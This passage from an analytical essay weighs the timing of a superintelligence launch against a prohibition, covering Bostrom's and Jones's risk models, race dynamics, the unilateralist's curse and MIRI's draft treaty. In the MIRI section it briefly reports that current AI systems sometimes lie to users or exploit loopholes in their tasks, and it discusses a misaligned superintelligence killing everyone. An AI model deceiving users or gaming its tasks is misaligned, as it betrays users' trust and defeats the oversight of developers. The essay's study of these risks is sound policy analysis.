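The waiting time follows from p* as before, but the threshold rises from 2% to about 19%. This is because the average living person in Bostrom's model has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, while the background risk to humanity in the earlier example was only 0.2% a year. A launch with a 5% risk of extinction should therefore go ahead at once, rather than wait nine years as it should have for humanity's sake. Binder found the same gap in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), where risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity,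 and actors who cared only about their own survival should accept more.

The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the thresholds in the second column follow from the formula.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | now | now | now | now | 58 years |
| 1% | 69% | now | now | now | 14 years | 36 years |
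| 10% | 19% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. Suppose the risk today is 50%, so a living person has a 50% chance of reaching the world after a successful launch. If safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year, waiting a year lowers that chance to 49.3%, because more people die during the year than the extra safety saves. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the chance rises to 53.6%, and it keeps rising for about nine years. If the cut is 90% a year, the chance is almost 93% after one year, and there is soon little risk left to remove. The longest waits are justified when the risk is very high and safety progress is slow but still fast enough to outweigh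 the deaths during the delay.

This argument for haste is weaker than the 97% figure makes it seem. Someone who thinks a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and who expects safety work to cut that risk by a tenth each year, should for purely selfish reasons want to wait most of a decade.

The model also exaggerates how many people die during a short delay. A constant 2.5% yearly risk of death gives the right average lifespan, but only 0.76% of people die each year (62 million out of about 8.2 billion), since most are far from old age. If the risk from launching falls by 10% a year, using this lower death rate reduces the launch threshold from 19% to about 6%. A society facing a 20% risk would then wait about 11 years instead of eight months. The right wait is probably somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it is still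 years long.

### Discounting, quality of life and attitudes to risk

Bostrom then adds several things people care about besides how long they live. The table shows the best delay when safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Model | Risk today 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
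| Life twice as good after success | now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes people more cautious because most of the gain lies in the distant future, while they could lose their lives tomorrow. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. If safety work makes no progress and the risk is 50%, discounting changes the best course from launching immediately to never launching.

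A better life after success justifies an earlier launch, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and risk that falls by 10% a year, no improvement in quality of life would justify launching immediately at a risk above 34%, because waiting raises the chance of success. If the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to launch sooner, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

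The last row allows for the fact that most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics for how fast extra years lose value, which implies only mild caution. Someone with these preferences would refuse that coin toss but accept it if winning multiplied their remaining years by 2.6. Many people would surely refuse that too. Even with this caution, the risk of extinction at the best launch date is 18% to 21% in the three cases in the table.

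### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks safety work will go faster once researchers have the actual system, because they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for another year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first sixteen months.

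If such a system existed today and risk fell by 5% a year during the middle period, the best pause before launching it would be about four months at an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends just as safety work slows down.

Now suppose that the system is five years away and that safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year in the meantime. Suppose also that people could choose both when to build the system and how long to pause before launching it. If the risk today was 20% or 50%, they would do best to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which means launching 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed. A year of delay leads to as many deaths before the system exists as afterwards, but safety work reduces the risk much more in a year spent with the system. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow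 to berth". If the risk today was 80%, they would do best to let the five years run and then pause for another 2.2.

Bostrom's advice depends on a burst of safety progress that he assumes and nobody has measured. It also assumes that hurrying does not make the system more dangerous, and that whoever builds it first will be able to pause. He estimates that the current leader is a few months ahead, which might not be long enough for the pause he recommends, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The months just before launch could also be dangerous if nearly finished systems spread biological weapons or provoked a war. If the death rate doubled in that period, the best pause at a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

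Developers can use safety tests to decide when to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance. In Bostrom's version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is at first, and its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that the system fails the test equals its current risk. Under the best policy in one scenario, a system that began at 1% risk is launched after an average of 1.4 years, and one that began at 99% after 8.9 years. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, but people still gain overall. The tests can identify a terrible system but cannot reliably tell a 10%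 risk from a 20% one. They are also of no use if the people in charge will launch regardless of the results.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date varies from person to person. In the basic formula, if the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, an elderly person with ten years left should want a launch within about four months, while a young person with sixty years left should want to wait almost thirteen years. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, so they too should prefer an earlier date.

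Many philosophers and economists give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this brings the best date forward, because the sick and the old may not live long enough to benefit if we wait for better odds. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger.

The conclusion changes if a life of about seventy years is already complete and further years add little. The young would then have the most to lose from a disaster, and the old would have little to gain from success. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people dislike the illness and loneliness of old age rather than the extra years, and superintelligence might cure both. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

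### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Longer life is only one of the benefits people expect from AI. The economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. The figures here are from his working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year for as long as people use it, and each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction, a figure Jones says he made up for illustration. Another year of use is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, the ratio of the 10% growth to the 1% risk. Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life starts out worth about six times annual consumption, and that multiple rises as people get richer.

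How fast the ratio rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches ten, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, nobody should use the AI, whatever γ is in this range. Poorer people should be more willing to gamble than richer people, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

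A second model has a single extinction risk at the start and allows AI to lengthen lives. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. "Longer lives" means that AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
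| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption is worth only a small risk, because the good that consumption can do a person is limited. The model sets no such limit on the benefit of longer life. As Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change a person's chance of being alive. The economic case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth. Bostrom's break-even risk is much higher than Jones's mainly because Bostrom assumes that lives become 35 times as long, while Jones assumes that they only double.

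Counting future people more heavily does not always make Jones's planner more cautious. If AI brings only wealth, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk towards zero. But if AI also lengthens lives, future generations benefit too, and in one of his examples the acceptable risk rises above 90%. In his simplest illustration, the number of births is fixed, and doubling everyone's lifespan for all time would be worth a 50% chance of extinction.

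That result holds only if the choice is between now and never. If safety research could make the same medicine available in fifty years at a much lower risk, the delay would make almost no difference to later generations, but people now alive might miss the benefit entirely. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait until nobody can reduce the risk further, and that his calculations apply after that point. Houlden's summary and extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) added safety progress during a pause to the model. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had affected the results, and that the corrected code showed some pausing was best in certain cases.

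### Leaving out future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects mainly that the paper considers only people now alive. He accuses Bostrom of publishing an argument for speed that Bostrom can disown when challenged, by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when the analysis they postpone might come too late.

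In Bostrom's defence, he says in both the paper's subtitle and its text that he considers only existing people, and he disclaims any policy advice. Philosophers often study one moral view at a time. He has also pointed out that voters and governments care much more about living citizens than about people in the distant future. But the advice to be swift to harbour is easy to quote without its assumptions, and the comparison to surgery encourages readers to forget that the patient is the whole species.

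This result depends heavily on counting only people now alive, and someone can reject most of the case for haste without caring mainly about future generations. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 20% risk today that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months. It rises to about six years if humanity's whole future counts for as much as the extra-long lives that living people stand to gain, and the background risk of extinction is 0.2% a year. If the future counts for ten times as much, the best delay is almost eighteen years.

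Treating extinction as a large number of individual deaths has another odd result. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies, so his basic model does not distinguish between a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people, with very long lives for the rest. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could carry on. Bostrom has replied that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. These points help to explain the horror at the second option, but they give no reason to think better of the first. Jones concedes that his model has the same feature, and that people who think extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths would accept less risk.

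### Consent and distribution

Häggström complains that Bostrom does not discuss consent at all. Most people would have no say in the launch of superintelligence, whereas a heart patient chooses to have the operation. Häggström grants that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks it reasonable to ask for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before the launch.

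Supporters of an early launch can answer that people who would die during a pause have not consented to the pause either. This is a fair point against a ban that lasts for generations, but it is weaker against a short delay. A short delay exposes people to a risk of death they already face, while a launch imposes a new risk on people who may not have wanted it. The question of consent is harder to avoid because, in Bostrom's own figures, no single launch date suits both old and young.

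The models also assume that everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in ten did, and the others lived out their usual 40 years, average life expectancy after success would be 176 years. The break-even risk in the choice between now and never would still be 77%, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but treats the matter as outside the scope of his paper.

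The models do not allow for outcomes that could be worse than death, such as a small group using superintelligence to rule everyone else, or a hostile system keeping people alive in misery. Bostrom also points out that a system with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a higher chance of building such a system.

### The medical promise and what people want

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33% instead of 97%. The 97% figure depends on medicine that stops ageing and reaches everybody. Bostrom considers a life expectancy of 1,400 years a cautious estimate, since it assumes that people would still die at the rate healthy young adults do now. But nobody has shown that medicine can stop human ageing.

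Slower and safer research might also deliver some of the same gains. If treatments for ageing arrived without superintelligence, people now alive could wait much longer for it. In the scenario where the system already exists and the risk is 50%, reducing the death rate to one in 1,400 a year lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if superintelligence is decades away. But he never estimates its probability, and in his main tables he assumes that the death rate does not change before the launch. His delays are therefore too short for anyone who expects great advances from ordinary medicine, or from AI well short of superintelligence.

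Counting years of life, even adjusted for quality, also leaves out much of what people want. Many want their children and grandchildren to outlive them, or want the world to go on after their deaths. Bostrom concludes that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake have grandchildren who would hurry to help them. Häggström replies that this covers only relatives who are already alive. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

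He may be wrong about that, and people's first reactions to such an unfamiliar choice may not show what they would want on reflection. Some who say they do not want to live for centuries may be imagining centuries of frailty. But launching on the assumption that they would change their minds is a kind of paternalism. Häggström does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects this kind because being wrong about what people want could result in everyone's death.

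## The case for prohibiting dangerous lines of research

The timing models discussed so far assume that somebody can choose when to take a dangerous step. In practice, several companies or governments often work on the same technology at once, and any of them can go ahead without the others. Supporters of prohibition argue that one of them can then take that step even if most of the people involved are careful.

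### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

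A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival succeed. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

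(s × e) / μ = 1 / n

s = μ / (e × n)

The chance of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if μ is at least e × n. More rivals and more enmity make the race more dangerous, while a high μ makes it safer because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
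|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row of the table, the race is more dangerous when teams have more information. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but if μ is 4, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own skill, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the winner is more likely to be a team strong enough to take precautions and stay ahead.

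The percentages are not forecasts, because in the model disaster is certain without precautions and no team can drop out.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) ask why firms would race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms race even though they can expect to lose from achieving it.

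An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Five firms have an equal chance of building AGI first. The winner gains 10 if it succeeds, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 15% whoever wins. The firm that builds AGI therefore has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A firm that drops out still faces the 15% risk from the others, an expected loss of 15. A firm that stays in also has a one-in-five chance of winning, which reduces its expected loss to 13.3. Each firm therefore stays in the race, although all five would be better off if nobody built AGI.

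In a summary from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda also reasons that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether it took part or not, so firms "may as well participate". This could explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while spending billions on development, since rules that bind everyone would let them all slow down.

These results support coordination more clearly than a ban. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, credible promises to go slowly and a cautious public project can all help in some circumstances. They also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it more dangerous only when the market is above the critical size. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms if it left them racing with less to spend on safety, whereas a prohibition is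 meant to end the race.

### The unilateralist's curse

Development can go wrong even without rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom could take some step alone. Each makes an honest but imperfect judgement of whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would in fact do harm, it takes only one mistaken person for it to go ahead. When each of N people has an independent chance p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one proceeds is

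P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a step safe, the chance that at least one takes it is about 40%. With twenty developers it is 64%, and with fifty it is 92%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, each of the ten developers could be wrong only about 0.5% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. A more recent case is the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

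The 40% figure assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. Developers who read the same papers and run the same tests will often make the same mistakes, and if their errors matched exactly, the chance that at least one of them errs would stay at 5%. Competition tends to raise the chance, since a developer who stands to profit may be more willing to believe that a step is safe.

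Bostrom and colleagues propose a milder remedy than a ban. They want people in this position to discuss the decision with the others, defer to the group, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one of their examples, if there is only one decision-maker, that person should act whenever they estimate that a step has positive value. With four decision-makers, each should act only when their estimate exceeds zero by at least the standard deviation of their errors.

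A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede history does not clearly support their principle. Dissidents who ignored the majority have often done good. But that record comes mostly from mistakes that people survived, so it is weak evidence about steps that could cause extinction.

Supporters of a ban on dangerous research can argue that a single collective decision should replace many separate ones. But a collective decision can wrongly block something useful. Bostrom and colleagues discuss how one mistaken member can cause this if every member of a group has a veto, as can happen in the United Nations Security Council.

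### Calls for prohibition

Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a famous early call for prohibition in *Wired* magazine. He worried that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules) might all produce things that copy themselves. Governments developed the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction, but companies were developing these technologies for profit. Using the technologies also would not require large facilities or rare materials. Joy wrote that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them".

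Joy saw the atomic bomb as a warning about the momentum of research. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues began building it because they feared Hitler would get one first, yet they continued after Germany surrendered. Joy thought the most likely reason was that the first test was almost ready.

Joy proposed "relinquishment: to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", which he thought would mean not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. According to an article on the website of IATP, an American institute for farm and trade policy, he cited the US decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. He also thought verifying relinquishment would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

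Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, gives some of the reasons for this view. An automated training process produces an AI's behaviour, rather than developers writing it by hand, so nobody can simply give a system a chosen goal or be sure how it will act in a new situation. Existing systems sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, even though developers try to prevent it. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only when systems are so capable that people could not recover from a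 failure.

These are good reasons to doubt that the first superintelligence will be safe, but they do not show that it will almost certainly kill everyone. Scher and colleagues need only the weaker claim, since they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences thought there was at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

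The campaign has also won support outside AI research. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. According to the Center for AI Safety, the early signatories included five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. The statement does not specify who would enforce the ban or how.

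### MIRI's proposed treaty

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty with detailed rules for such a prohibition. It measures AI training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and computing power against the H100, a chip widely used for AI.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
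| Training with more than 10^22 FLOP, up to those limits | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
| Smaller training runs | Allowed without approval |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier | Banned or monitored |

By 2025, companies had already trained some models that exceeded the main limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The limit on clusters would affect few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Those 16 chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

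The research ban is the most unusual part of the draft. Scher and colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea, but they think this one is necessary because better methods keep reducing the computing power that training requires. They cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, training that takes 10^24 FLOP today would, in just over four years, take less than 10^22, which developers could use without approval. Eventually home computers might be enough, and governments would have to monitor those or give up. The draft would still allow research on particular applications, such as drug discovery.

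The United States and China would run the treaty together at first, and each could veto any decision. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every monitored training run in writing before it began and be present during it. A technical body would track chips from the factory onwards, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. A country under suspicion would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only once the United States and China had both agreed to the inspection. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, which is a serious weakness. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence agencies as well.

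Members could impose sanctions on a country that persisted, whether or not it belonged to the treaty, and then, as a last resort, sabotage its AI facilities or launch military strikes on them. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver should brake early because nobody knows where the edge is. He also identified weaknesses in the plan. Large data centres use as much power as a town and are hard to hide, but inspectors might miss smaller ones, and a research ban looks hard to verify.

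Because the political will for the full treaty does not yet exist, Scher and colleagues suggest building up to it, starting with exchanging information. But the race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that greater openness could make a race more dangerous if limits did not follow soon. In the table above, two moderately hostile teams face no risk when nobody knows any team's skill, but a 42% risk when everyone knows every team's skill.

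### Why a long delay might be worth it

The treaty might last for decades, and the previous section showed how much people now alive could lose as a result. In his 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom gave the classic argument for accepting such losses. He began with a calculation that seems to favour speed. A mature civilisation could settle the nearby galaxies and support enormous numbers of people there, so each second of delay loses the potential for about 10^14 human lives, on his more cautious estimate.

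But that civilisation could last for billions of years, so even a delay of centuries would lose only a tiny part of what is possible, while extinction would lose all of it. If T is the length of the future, S is the chance of surviving to enjoy it, and a delay would raise that chance by ΔS, the longest delay worth accepting is

D = T × ΔS / (S + ΔS)

If humanity's future could last a billion years, a delay that raised the chance of survival from 90% to 91% would be worthwhile as long as it was shorter than about 11 million years. Bostrom likewise concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

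The argument depends on counting the lives of future people, including those who will exist only if humanity survives, as fully as the lives of people now alive. Someone with a person-affecting view will reject it. The argument also requires valuing a benefit in the distant future as much as the same benefit today. If people discounted future benefits by 1% a year, the same gain in survival would be worth a delay of only about 13 months.

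Accepting both premises does not mean that humanity should wait 11 million years, because other dangers continue during a delay. Natural hazards alone, at the upper limit cited earlier, would leave humanity almost no chance of surviving that long. In the earlier timing example, the best wait is still about nine years, however valuable the future is. The argument shows that lost time matters very little compared with survival, but not whether a longer delay would make survival more likely.

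It also assumes that the delay will end, since permanent stagnation would lose almost as much of this future as extinction would.

### Would a ban stop the right people?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that giving up a whole field would drive it underground, leaving the least responsible people with a monopoly on dangerous expertise. He also thought that nobody could isolate and stop a field such as nanotechnology, because it grows out of a trend towards smaller parts across all technology. A broad ban would also mean telling people with cancer that scientists had stopped work on new treatments.

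Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, or a design in which self-copying machines must get their copying instructions from a secure central computer. He took comfort from the fight against computer viruses, whose damage he put at less than a thousandth of the benefit of computer networks. But a network can recover from many infections while its defenders learn, whereas humanity could not recover from extinction.

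The philosopher Max More argued in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that a worldwide ban had practically no chance of success, because billions of people would not give up technologies that offered them medicine, wealth and military power. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, since it would disarm responsible countries and leave everyone else free to continue. More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might save them from hell. He thought Joy made relinquishment look attractive by assuming that it would work and require little sacrifice.

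A ban that only careful developers obey can increase the risk of catastrophe. In a hypothetical race, nine careful developers and one reckless one are each equally likely to build a new technology first. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if a careful developer wins and 50% if the reckless one does, so the overall risk without a ban is 9.5%. If only the careful developers obey a ban, the risk rises to 50%. The ban reduces the risk only if it has more than an 81% chance of stopping the reckless developer.

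Supporters of prohibition can reasonably argue that a terrorist group cannot build superintelligence in a basement. Training the most powerful models takes thousands of expensive chips, and Scher estimates that only about three factories make the most important component.

A ban is harder to defend for genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the technologies Bill Joy feared, than for AI. He worried that small groups might need only knowledge to misuse them, but that would also make a ban very hard to enforce. AI would pose a similar problem if training became cheap enough, which is why MIRI's proposed treaty also restricts research.

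More's point about disarmament is strongest for technologies that help whoever has them. If a new weapon lets one country dominate another, a country that gives it up is at a disadvantage. Scher replies that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with what people want, would kill everyone, including its builders. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat, but one that trusted its own engineers might still build it. Scher and colleagues would allow the use of force partly because some leaders may wrongly think that superintelligence would serve them.

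More also rejected Joy's values. He wrote that survival alone was not enough, and that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's odds, because it would prolong disease and ageing and restrict the search for knowledge. Evidence about risk cannot fully settle that disagreement. But extinction would end the search for knowledge, so More's values would also justify a short ban if it removed a large risk.

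### If the danger is smaller than feared

A ban that lasts for decades improves humanity's chance of survival only if it removes more risk than builds up in the meantime. The table shows how far the risk of launching a technology would have to fall by the end of a thirty-year ban to meet this condition, assuming the technology would end the background risk if it succeeded.

| Risk of launching today | Needed after 30 years, if background risk is 0.2% a year | If it is 0.05% a year |
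|---|---|---|
| 1% | impossible | impossible |
| 5% | impossible | below 3.6% |
| 10% | below 4.4% | below 8.6% |
| 20% | below 15.1% | below 18.8% |
| 50% | below 46.9% | below 49.2% |

If superintelligence is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, even modest progress in safety would justify a thirty-year ban. If the risk is 5%, a ban that long might do more harm than good even if safety research removed the risk entirely. Two people who agree that superintelligence is dangerous can therefore disagree about a long ban if one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 50%.

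Whether a thirty-year ban on superintelligence would save lives overall also depends on the estimated risk of extinction. At the present rate, about 1.9 billion people would die in that time. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, a ban that removed a 10% risk of extinction would save about 820 million of the people now alive, on average, but more than twice as many would die during the ban. On this simple count, the ban saves more lives than it loses only if it removes a risk of more than about 23%. The count understates the case for the ban in some ways, because many of those who died would be old, and nobody knows whether superintelligence would save them. But someone who thinks the risk is around 10% would still need to care about future generations, or doubt that superintelligence would prevent so many deaths, to favour so long a halt.

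Scher and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the danger is a reason to stop early. Nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous, and controls would be harder once one existed, because inspectors would have to monitor how people used it as well as how they trained new ones. The researchers accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last longer in case the problem proves hard. Leaders could end it early if safety research went well.

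People can lift a research ban that turns out to be unnecessary and lose only time, but nobody can undo an extinction. This is a good argument for prohibition as long as the ban is easy to end.

### How a ban would end

The draft treaty has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once safety researchers have had years of success and experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse, and they want the system to be built by a cautious project under worldwide monitoring. The October 2025 statement calls for scientific consensus and public support but doesn't specify how much of either would be enough.

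These conditions are demanding, and the ban could make some of them harder to meet. It would rule out the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects once researchers have the actual system. Researchers could still experiment on existing models and on small new ones, but they might never be sure that their results applied to far more capable systems. Some developers hope to have early AGI systems do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues respond that those systems might be too weak to solve the problem or too dangerous to trust.

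Because each member of the treaty's council can veto lifting the ban, the council is unlikely to lift it too early but may keep it too long. Suppose each member has an independent 5% chance of misjudging whether superintelligence is safe. A two-member council would lift the ban in only 0.25% of cases where superintelligence was unsafe, but would keep it in almost 10% of cases where it was safe. With ten members, the second figure would rise to 40%, by the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. Members could vote again later, so a mistake need not be permanent, but a country that benefited from the ban might keep objecting for reasons unrelated to safety.

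A ban that cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 5% would still reduce the chance of a flourishing future if the chance of it never being lifted were more than about 16%. Supporters of prohibition who accept Bostrom's 2003 argument therefore have as much reason to worry about how the ban ends as about how to enforce it.

Scher and colleagues worry more that the ban would end too soon. They think a country might leave or run a secret project, and that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk that somebody else is building superintelligence and the risk of building it themselves. If leaders chose to build it, the ban would end even if the conditions for lifting it had not been met.

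## The case for policing use, and the danger of tyranny

A ban on research gives up the good uses of a technology along with the bad ones. Another approach is to allow research but stop people from using the results destructively. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom works out how much policing that might take. He describes policing so drastic that some critics think the police would become a greater danger than the weapons.

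### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back, because people cannot un-invent a technology. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

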